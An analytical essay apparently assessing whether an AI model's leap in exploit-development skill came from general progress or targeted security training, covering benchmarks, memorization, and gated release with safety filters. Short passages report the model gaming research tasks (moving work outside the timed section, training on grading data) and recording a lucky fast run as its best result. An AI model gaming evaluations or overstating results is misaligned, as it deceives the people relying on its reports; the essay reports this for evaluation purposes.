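Mythos Preview also improved outside security. It beat Opus 4.6 on every test in Anthropic's April 2026 summary of its capabilities, including several that have little to do with code. It was about five months ahead of the trend in earlier Claude models, but perhaps only one or two months ahead of the trend across all companies.

### Scores by domain

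The scores below come from Mythos Preview's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic ran the model at its highest reasoning setting and averaged most of the results over five trials. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 a month earlier, so GPT-5.4's scores show roughly what other companies' models could already do.

| Area | Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Near the maximum? |
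|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | – | Yes |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 57.7% | No |
| Long-context work | GraphWalks | 38.7% | 80.0% | 21.4% | No |
| Mathematics | USAMO 2026 | 42.3% | 97.6% | 95.2% | Yes |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 91.3% | 94.5% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 39.8% | No |
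| Scientific figures | LAB-Bench FigQA, no tools | 58.5% | 79.7% | – | No |
| Computer use | OSWorld | 72.7% | 79.6% | 75.0% | No |
| Web research | BrowseComp | 83.7% | 86.9% | – | Yes |

The three-point gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, is a poor measure of how much the model improved, because the benchmark was nearly saturated. BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, was also nearly saturated, and its score doesn't capture how much more efficient the model became. Mythos Preview used about 226,000 tokens per task, roughly a fifth of what Opus 4.6 used for its best result.

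Three of the tests with more room for improvement don't require the model to write code. GraphWalks fills the model's context (the text it can consider at once) with a large network of randomly labeled points, and the model must find those that lie a given number of steps from a starting point. Mythos Preview doubled Opus 4.6's score. It also scored 21 points higher on questions about figures in biology papers and 17 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. These three results are the best evidence in the table that the improvement extended beyond programming.

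In mathematics, the size of the jump depends almost entirely on which model Mythos Preview is compared with. USAMO is a six-problem proof competition, and the 2026 contest took place after Anthropic stopped collecting training data for Mythos Preview, so the model could not have memorized the solutions. Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.6 but only two points higher than GPT-5.4, so most of the gain was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Three AI models graded the proofs. Two were Anthropic's own, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no faults in 58 of the 60 solutions.

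Mythos Preview's gain in computer use was modest. In OSWorld, a model operates a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard and can take up to 100 actions per task. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, finds that Mythos Preview's OSWorld score is about what the trend across all companies would predict. If the model had become much more reliable at long tasks of every kind, its OSWorld score should have jumped more.

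### Did the model remember the answers?

The software engineering scores show some of the largest gains but are also the most open to doubt. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real problems in public software projects, and the solutions may be in the training data. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, such as tests that reject correct solutions. These flawed problems number about 82, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. Mythos Preview failed only 6.1 percent of the benchmark, so it must have passed more than half of them. *How good is Mythos?* takes this as a sign of memorization. A model could also pass some of the flawed problems by guessing an unstated detail, such as the function name a test expects.

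Anthropic tried to detect and exclude problems with memorized solutions. At the detector's main setting, this removed 8 to 15 percent of the problems in each SWE-bench test and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement. But the detector was imperfect, and *How good is Mythos?* cites a simulation by K. Matthew Dupree in which such a detector makes gains from memorization look genuine.

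SWE-bench Pro was meant to reduce memorization by using projects whose licenses make them less likely to appear in training data. Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the all-company trend on this benchmark, which was the model's best result on any of the high-quality benchmarks in the blog post. However, Anthropic's detector gave the model's solutions a higher median probability of memorization on SWE-bench Pro (42 percent) than on SWE-bench Verified (35 percent). Either SWE-bench Pro was also in the training data or the detector is unreliable.

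Time limits affected another coding result. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on a variety of command-line tasks, Mythos Preview scored 82 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1 percent. When Anthropic used a corrected version of the test and extended the time limit to four hours, Mythos Preview scored 92.1 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 75.3 percent. The gap grew from about 7 points to about 17, although neither model had changed.

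### AI research tasks

Anthropic also tested the model on a suite of tasks from AI research and related engineering. Nearly all recent models exceed the suite's thresholds, so it can no longer show that a model falls short of the company's capability threshold for AI research. Several tasks have no maximum score, however, and can still be used to compare models.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
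|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program that runs on AI chips | 190 times | 399 times |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34 times | 52 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 |

The first result is less impressive than it looks. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools, more than Mythos Preview did with the standard tools. Under standard conditions, the older Opus 4.5 achieved a 252-fold speedup and beat Opus 4.6, so this task doesn't rank models reliably. Mythos Preview also found ways to cheat on two of the other tasks, by moving work outside the timed part of a program and by training a forecasting model on the data used to grade it. Anthropic excluded those attempts.

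Outside testers tried an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning problem, which avoids most concerns about memorization. The solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test those four insights.

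The testers also saw that the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These faults and a shortage of time kept it from finding the last insight. The testers thought the problem might be unusually suitable for AI because it was well defined and gave clear, fairly fast feedback. The result is therefore good evidence of progress on research with a measurable goal, but weaker evidence about research in which someone must first decide what to measure.

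Anthropic's staff saw similar problems in daily use. After one attempt to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran the same code to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an unusually fast run as a new best result, although it had noted a slower figure as the stable median.

Progress on a biology task was smaller. In the task, a model predicts how well RNA sequences will perform a function and then designs better ones, using unpublished data. Mythos Preview's average result was in the top quarter of human participants, but Anthropic describes the improvement over Opus 4.6 as moderate.

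### Anthropic's overall index

To combine results like these, Anthropic built the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of Epoch AI's index. Like the original, the AECI fits a single ability score for each model, but it uses different data. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ones.

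Anthropic used the index to check whether its progress had sped up. It took the Claude models that had each set a new company record, fitted one straight line up to a chosen model and another from that model onward, and divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models it chose.

The highest figure is fragile because, with the break at Opus 4.6, the second line runs between just two models that Anthropic launched two months apart. If the company had launched Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, that line would have been about half as steep. Anthropic found that the slope rose under each of its three choices, but that the size of the change varied significantly with the data and methods.

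The score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure the limits of its ability, and the error bars were large. Anthropic warned that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could give the model's strengths more or less weight. It used the benchmarks it already tracked, which avoids choosing them to suit the result, but the selection still reflects what the company considers worth measuring.

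Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 gives a simpler measure. The company fitted a straight line to the scores of eight record-setting Claude models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which is about 5 months of progress at that rate (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

### Five months and seven months

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead on the Cyber-ECI and about 5 months ahead on the AECI. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show that 5 months of the security jump came from general progress and 2 from something specific to security.

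One difference is the baseline. The AECI figure compares Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while the Cyber-ECI trend includes models from every company. Anthropic was somewhat behind the leaders in general capability before April. On Epoch AI's public index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day, scored 156.2. A model can be far ahead of its own family's trend but only slightly ahead of the field, as the USAMO result illustrates. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi argues that comparing Claude models with one another is the right approach. That is a reasonable way to test whether Anthropic's progress sped up, but the result can't be compared with an industry-wide security trend.

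The uncertainty is also larger than the difference between the two leads. Even if the AECI lead were exactly 5 months, subtracting it from the Cyber-ECI interval of 3 to 13 months would give a difference of −2 to 8 months. A month of progress in security need not represent the same improvement as a month in general capability, because each index measures months along its own trend.

A more basic problem is that the AECI may include security tests. When describing the index, Anthropic does not say whether it does. If it does, using the AECI to explain the security jump is partly circular, because the jump would have helped raise the score.

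Suppose a model is 7 months ahead of trend in security and on trend in everything else. An index that gave security a fifth of the weight would put the model 1.4 months ahead overall. Someone might cite that lead as evidence of broad improvement, although all of it came from security. Removing security from the index would reduce the lead to zero. The right way to test whether a jump extends beyond one domain is therefore to use an index that excludes that domain.

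Circularity probably doesn't explain the whole AECI lead. In the same example, security would need over 70 percent of the weight to produce a 5-month lead by itself, and the table of scores shows large gains in other domains. The true influence of each test is harder to calculate because the AECI doesn't use fixed weights. If many of its few hard benchmarks tested security, security would affect the score more than its share of the benchmarks suggests. But Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's security tests, which limits how much those tests could raise its score.

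### An index without security

Epoch AI's public index of general capability has almost no security benchmarks, so it comes close to measuring ability outside security. *Included benchmarks* lists tests in areas including chess puzzles, research-level mathematics and software engineering, and Epoch AI had to add 34 security benchmarks to build the Cyber-ECI. But the general index has no score for Mythos Preview.

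*How good is Mythos?* estimates the missing score in several ways, all of them relative to the trend across companies.

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of trend | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's benchmarks for which Anthropic reported results | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same, with SWE-bench Pro replacing SWE-bench Verified and a few tests added | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
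| Conversion of the AECI score, based on models that have both | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

Any security content in the AECI also affects the third method, so the first two are the better test. Their main weakness is that they depend on a few benchmarks. Leaving out SWE-bench Pro, whose problems may have been memorized, would lower the second estimate by 0.9 points, or nearly a month of progress. The blog post also dates Mythos Preview by its announcement and other models by their general release, which may exaggerate Mythos Preview's lead.

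Fable 5's public score provides a partial check, because Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90 percent interval of 159.3 to 165.8. A straight line through the record-setting models from September 2024 to March 2026 reaches about 161 at Fable 5's launch, so the model was roughly a month ahead of the trend.

Fable 5's safeguards complicate this check. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its general index on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 took over in about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions, but Fable 5 still came first. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's standing fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. Public scores may therefore understate what the underlying model can do.

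The model's estimated lead over the whole industry is one or two months in general capability and seven months in exploit development, which suggests that most of the security lead did not extend to other domains. The general lead is also close to the 2.0 months predicted from a seven-month jump using the earlier illustrative variances. But the ranges for the two leads overlap between 3 and 4.5 months, so the leads could still be similar.

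Saturation could also have hidden part of the general lead, as it did at first in security. *How good is Mythos?* estimated the security lead at only 0.75 months, using older tests and, in several cases, the early checkpoint. A few weeks later, Epoch AI estimated seven months. Harder general tests might have shown a larger lead too, although Fable 5's score doesn't suggest a revision that large.

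## Did targeted training cause the jump?

Mythos Preview was probably further ahead in exploit development than in general capability. Anthropic rejects one obvious explanation for the difference, that the model was trained on security tasks. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They say the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy," and that the same improvements made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities.

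The wording does not rule out some security training. Suppose a developer rewards a model for repairing vulnerabilities. To check a repair, the model has to understand how an attacker would reach the faulty code. It may get better at attacking as a result, even though nobody asked it to write exploits.

Anthropic has at least recruited people for targeted training in cybersecurity. Its undated job posting *Research Engineer* advertises a position on a "Cybersecurity RL" (reinforcement learning) team, which works on secure coding, repairing vulnerabilities and other defensive skills. The team's engineers design training tasks, and their work goes into production training runs. The posting doesn't name a model, so we can't tell from it what went into Mythos Preview.

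It does suggest what "general improvements" might mean. The larger reinforcement learning group that includes the security team says it has significantly affected the autonomy, coding and reasoning of Anthropic's models. Carlini and colleagues attribute the jump to the same three abilities. Even if they are right, the cause could be reinforcement learning on programming rather than improvement at everything.

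### The case for security training

Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the training data, so the case for deliberate security training is circumstantial. Security suits reinforcement learning well because successful attacks are easy to check and open-source projects supply an enormous number of targets. Anthropic could also have adapted the security tests from its safety evaluations into training tasks.

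A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes earns them. Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working Firefox exploit, so it would rarely have earned a reward given only for complete exploits. But a developer could first reward smaller achievements, such as crashing the program or gaining control of part of its memory. Once the model managed those, complete exploits might become common enough to reward, and the model could then improve rapidly.

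Mythos Preview's gains were uneven and largest in exploit development, which fits this explanation. A larger pretraining run would probably produce modest gains almost everywhere, while added practice would produce sharp gains in the skills the developer targeted. Even the doubled score on the GraphWalks network puzzles might reflect practice, because a program can generate endless examples and check the answers.

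All this shows only that Anthropic could have trained the model on security. The uneven results are also weak evidence of targeted training, since exploit development could stand out just because its tasks are long.

The Decoder reports that AISI, after testing GPT-5.5, concluded that Mythos Preview's skills were a byproduct of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding rather than a one-off. OpenAI reached a similar level soon after Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the skills depended on something unique to Anthropic. But OpenAI could have trained its model on security too, so its results don't show whether such training was necessary.

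### A model without deliberate security training

Opus 5 allows a more direct test, because Anthropic says it "did not deliberately train" the model on security tasks. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the AECI (95 percent interval 158.0 to 167.3), close to Mythos 5's 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). If only Mythos 5 had security training, the difference in their security scores should show what that training added.

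Opus 4.8 is the baseline for Opus 5 because Anthropic says it avoided security training for both models. If so, Opus 5's gains in security must have come from something else. The last column of the table shows how much Opus 5 closed the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average achievements, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
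| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox: at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| OSS-Fuzz: at least a basic crash | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Anthropic's system cards conflict on one of these numbers. The Mythos 5 card reports that Opus 4.8 scored on 61.5 percent of OSS-Fuzz targets, while the Opus 4.8 card reports that it failed on 61.5 percent. The Mythos 5 card is probably correct, because Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5, which scored on 54.5 percent of targets, as slightly less capable than Opus 4.8. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because Opus 5 closed at least 97 percent of the gap either way.

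Opus 5 nearly caught up with Mythos 5 on every measure that gives credit for partial progress. On complete attacks, it closed between 31 and 75 percent of the gap. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 turned 131 of its 218 partial successes (60 percent) into full exploits, while Mythos 5 turned 221 of 225 (98 percent). Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but substantially worse at exploiting them.

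Some of that difference could arise because small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. If ExploitBench's 16 achievements were a chain of equally hard steps, the two models' averages would imply about 94.4 percent reliability per step for Opus 5 and 95.2 percent for Mythos 5. Opus 5 would then produce about 87 percent as many full exploits as Mythos 5. It produced 75 percent as many, so compounding might explain around half of the shortfall. The rest suggests that Opus 5 had particular trouble with the hardest steps.

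The OSS-Fuzz takeovers are too few for a precise estimate. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 and 13 would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. CyScenarioBench is also a small test, since Anthropic used only nine of its challenges. The company has separately reported 16.6 percent for Opus 4.8 on that benchmark, so scores from different reports shouldn't be mixed.

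Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos Preview is more relevant to the original jump. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 achievements on ExploitBench, slightly fewer than Opus 5. It made at least partial progress in 86.8 percent of Firefox attempts, almost the same as Opus 5, but produced full exploits in 70.8 percent, compared with Opus 5's 52.4 percent. It also achieved 12 takeovers on OSS-Fuzz to Opus 5's four.

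Within four months of Mythos Preview's announcement, Opus 5 had matched much of its performance, although Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's security trend, so Opus 5 also seems to have been ahead of the trend on several measures. That would be surprising if deliberate security training were the only way to get ahead of it.

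### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI found an even smaller difference on its simulated networks. An early checkpoint of Opus 5, given the same budget as the Mythos models, completed the corporate network, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview each completed it in 6 of 10.

A third network, Doing Life, adds basic defenses such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed all 23 of its steps. Opus 5 reached step 22, one further than either Mythos model, but averaged fewer steps than both. On Cooling Tower, the industrial control system, Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to finish it. AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks.

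These networks contain weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to find them and use them in the right order, but may not have to build a new exploit for a modern browser. That may be why Opus 5 kept up with the Mythos models here and fell behind on Firefox. If special training did help Mythos 5, it seems to have helped mainly with exploit development.

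Results on ExploitGym are mixed. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 when each has two hours but falls behind when each has six. A tester who used only the two-hour limit might conclude that security training made almost no difference. Each model also judges whether its own successful exploits used the intended flaw, so differences in judging could affect the scores.

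### What else differs between the models

The comparison assumes that Mythos 5 had security training, but Anthropic has not said so. The system cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 describe the models' training data in almost the same way, as a mix of public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The introduction to Mythos 5's security results leaves out the statement about deliberate training that appears in the cards for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. This omission suggests that Mythos 5 may have had security training, but doesn't confirm it. If Mythos 5 had no security training either, the remaining gap must have another cause.

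Opus 5 may have learned about security even without deliberate training in it. Its training data extends to May 2026, a month after Carlini and colleagues published detailed accounts of Mythos Preview's exploits, so the data may include those accounts and many others. Opus 5 would also have practiced programming, and learning to debug memory errors in C teaches much of what an attacker needs. Anthropic reports that some of Opus 5's largest gains over Opus 4.8 were in agentic coding, where the model writes and tests software with little supervision.

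A Mythos model could have written some of the synthetic data used to train Opus 5, though Anthropic doesn't say which models produced it. If so, Opus 5 could have acquired some of that model's security skill without training on any security tasks. Examples of careful debugging, for instance, might teach habits that also help with exploits. That would weaken the comparison, because part of the gain attributed to general improvement would come from whatever training the Mythos model had.

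Model size could also matter. Anthropic doesn't disclose how large either model is, but Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. A smaller model might match a larger one on most tests but retain fewer obscure details of memory layouts or browser defenses. In that case, Opus 5 would be worse at exploitation even with identical training.

The AECI scores are also too imprecise to show that the models are equal in general capability. If their errors are independent, the 95 percent interval for Opus 5's lead runs from about −5 to 7 points. At the earlier Claude trend of 13.6 points a year, Opus 5 could be anywhere from about 4 months behind to 6 months ahead. A model 4 months behind in general capability would probably do worse in security even with the same security training.

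Results on individual tasks suggest that the models are close but have different strengths. Opus 5 sped up the training of a language model that engineers had already optimized by 14.2 times, compared with 8.4 for Mythos 5. On a task that involved writing a compiler, Opus 5 passed 80.9 percent of the complex tests and Mythos 5 passed 85.3 percent. If the AECI includes security benchmarks, Opus 5 must be somewhat stronger in other areas to have reached the same score, and the comparison would understate how far its security skills lag behind its other abilities.

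The gap in exploits could partly reflect a weakness that Opus 5 also showed outside security. Anthropic asked both models to plan a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in the other. Exploit development also requires long stretches of trial and error, so the same habit could explain why Opus 5 fell behind when given six hours on ExploitGym.

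But this is only three runs, and Opus 5 did well on AISI's networks, which also require long, persistent work. A general weakness on long projects is possible, but it doesn't fit all the evidence.

Sonnet 5, which Anthropic launched between Mythos 5 and Opus 5, provides a second test. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train this model on security either. Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench or Firefox, though it is much less capable than Opus 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from descriptions, it succeeded 52.7 percent of the time, down from 65.2 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But it did better than Sonnet 4.6 on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox.

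The drop shows that a newer model doesn't always improve on every security test, and it is hard to explain if general capability alone determines security scores. Sonnet 5 may have had less training in the particular skills CyberGym tests, or it may have stopped its attempts too soon. Anthropic gives no explanation.

Among Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's security tests, according to the system card for the 5.1 models. This comparison is less informative because Mythos 5.1 is newer, and its general abilities may have improved too.

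The Opus 5 results are good evidence that deliberate security training isn't necessary for most of the partial progress and a sizable share of the complete attacks. They are weaker evidence about how Mythos Preview acquired its skills, since two models can reach the same score in different ways. To find out, Anthropic could train two copies of one checkpoint further with equal compute, giving security tasks to only one. It has not published such an experiment.

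### Does training in one domain spread?

Researchers have run experiments like this on smaller models, mostly in other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 open reasoning-tuned models on math, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. For most of the models that did well at math, the gains did not carry over to other areas.

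Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on math alone. The gains from reinforcement learning generalized well to other subjects. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often made the model worse at other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

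The method of training can therefore matter as much as its subject. If reinforcement learning on math can improve a model's work in other fields, reinforcement learning on programming could plausibly improve its work in security, which is much more closely related. This makes Anthropic's account more credible. Even if security training had caused the jump in security, the jump wouldn't necessarily be narrow, because that training could have improved other abilities too.

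How far the gains spread seems to depend on what a model already knows. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled about 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: math, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved readily at math, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, when trained on other domains. Logic, simulation and tables are rarer in that data, and models needed direct training on them to improve much.

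Security probably has elements of both. The web is full of code, bug reports and explanations of common vulnerabilities, so models might get better at finding flaws by practicing programming. There are far fewer complete examples of how to escape a modern browser's sandbox, so that skill might require direct practice. Opus 5 was strong at discovery and weaker at exploitation, as one would expect in that case. But neither experiment tested exploit development, and both used much smaller models than Anthropic's, with far less training.

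Experiments show that targeted training can improve a model's scores on security tests. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on security text, and it matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on some security tests. These tests mainly measure knowledge, however, and a model can answer questions about vulnerabilities well without being able to exploit one.

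In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to reconstruct the steps a player might have taken from public write-ups of hacking competitions, then trained other models on those steps. The trained models' success rates on three sets of hacking challenges were up to 13.1 percentage points higher than those of the original models. Each trained model started from the same weights as the original it was compared with, so the training probably caused the improvement.

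The 13-point gain is much smaller than the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on Firefox. The comparison is loose, because hacking competitions are a different task and a large developer could train a stronger model for much longer. Still, these experiments show that targeted training can improve hacking performance, as the narrow reading requires.

### Can a developer remove one domain?

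If security skill depends mostly on separate training or knowledge, a developer should be able to reduce it without making the model worse at other things. That should be much harder if the skill comes from coding and reasoning. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training, meaning it tried to lower the model's security skills while preserving its other abilities.

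Anthropic later reported the following scores, all with safeguards off.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average achievements | 3.17 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| CyberGym: flaws reproduced | 65.2% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox: at least partial progress | 8.8% | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 0% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

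Opus 4.7 has no obvious gap in its security skills, so if Anthropic did reduce them, much of the skill remained. It beat Sonnet 4.6 on all four measures. On OSS-Fuzz, it reached the second-highest tier on three targets, while Opus 4.8 did not reach that tier on any target.

Anthropic's effort to reduce Opus 4.7's security skills may have had some effect. According to thezvi's summary of its system card, Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering but had similar security skills, as we would expect if the effort partly succeeded. Six weeks later, Opus 4.8 made partial progress on Firefox almost twice as often as Opus 4.7. It may have regained skills that Anthropic had suppressed, or it may simply have been a better model.

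These explanations can't be separated without a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment. Anthropic doesn't describe the method or say how much of its effect remained in the released model. If Opus 4.8 inherited some of the suppression and Opus 5 didn't, part of the gain between them would reflect recovered security skill rather than general improvement.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) provides a clearer example of removing one domain. The researchers filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

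This shows that at least some domain knowledge can be separated from general capability. A model can be much worse in one domain than another model of the same size, trained in the same way, because it never read the relevant text. Two models that score the same on a general index could therefore differ greatly in one domain because of their training data.

Security knowledge may be harder to isolate than dangerous biology. A filter can remove a paper on modifying a virus without removing much ordinary biology, but a filter that removed everything useful for attacking software would also remove explanations of memory management, debugging and secure programming. Filtered models can also make up for missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. In security tests, the model often has the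 source code and can run experiments until something works, so it can discover some of what a filter removed.

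## What does each reading imply for domain-gated release?

A developer can restrict a model's hacking skills without knowing where they came from, because an attacker could use them either way. But the cause affects whether other domains need restrictions too, how much ordinary work those restrictions will disrupt, and how soon a competitor will offer the same skills without restrictions.

### Forms of gating

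The simplest kind of domain-gated release is to give the model to only a few organizations. Project Glasswing began this way in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. This kept Mythos Preview's exploits away from the public, but it also withheld everything else the model could do, such as helping a law firm with contracts.

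In June, Anthropic split one model into Fable 5, which anyone can use for general work, and Mythos 5, which is less restricted. Each domain has its own filters. For example, Anthropic planned to offer selected biologists a version with the biology filters off and the security filters on.

Developers can also loosen the filters for users they have vetted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for security professionals. In October, Anthropic expanded the program to three levels of access, added Mythos 5.1, and moved Glasswing's members into one of the levels.

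OpenAI's similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.4-Cyber as a variant "trained to be cyber-permissive," so OpenAI changed the model itself, not just its safeguards. By May, according to Machine Herald (2026), OpenAI had a public model with standard restrictions, a middle tier with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber at the top.

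Another option is to sell the model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this approach in Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning service. Mythos 5 scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask it to turn a flaw into an attack.

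### How a request passes through the filters

A probe screens all traffic to Opus 5 by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second model partly on attacks that automated systems generated to get past the filters.

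After a block, Anthropic's apps answer with an older model and notify the user. Software that calls the model directly receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has turned on automatic fallback. If an agent is halfway through a long coding job, fallback lets a weaker model continue, while a refusal may stop the job.

Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

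| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development; testing a network by attacking it | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find; scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
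| Benign | Debugging; secure coding; analyzing logs | Allow |

A stricter filter catches more disguised attacks but interrupts more legitimate work. Anthropic calls the extra strictness a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In tests with fallback turned off, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive security tasks, but these tests didn't include attempts to evade the filters.

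### If the skill is separate

On the narrow reading, a gate around security may cover most of the new danger, because the model's other abilities have not improved unusually fast. The developer might not need a gate if it left security exercises out of training, and could then sell the resulting model to everyone. Opus 4.8 gives a rough idea of such a model. It hardly ever produced a full exploit on ExploitBench, though it is also weaker than Mythos 5 in general.

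Leaving a skill out of a model offers better protection than filtering its use. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have all of Mythos 5's security skills. A thief would gain much less from a model that had never learned to escape a browser's sandbox.

But if one company can add a skill through a training program, others probably can too. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (April 2026) argued that competitors mainly lacked Anthropic's security training environments, example data and supporting infrastructure, which they could rebuild without enormous computing power. Millidge therefore expected open models, whose weights anyone can download, to reach similar attack skill "within a year." A developer can't take back an open model or force users to keep its filters, so Glasswing's restrictions would then have delayed wide access to that skill by at most a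 year.

The first official evidence came in July, when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly behind the most recent leading models. The figures below come from ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026) and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2 is an earlier open model from another Chinese company.

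| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench's 41 bugs | – | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a simulated network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

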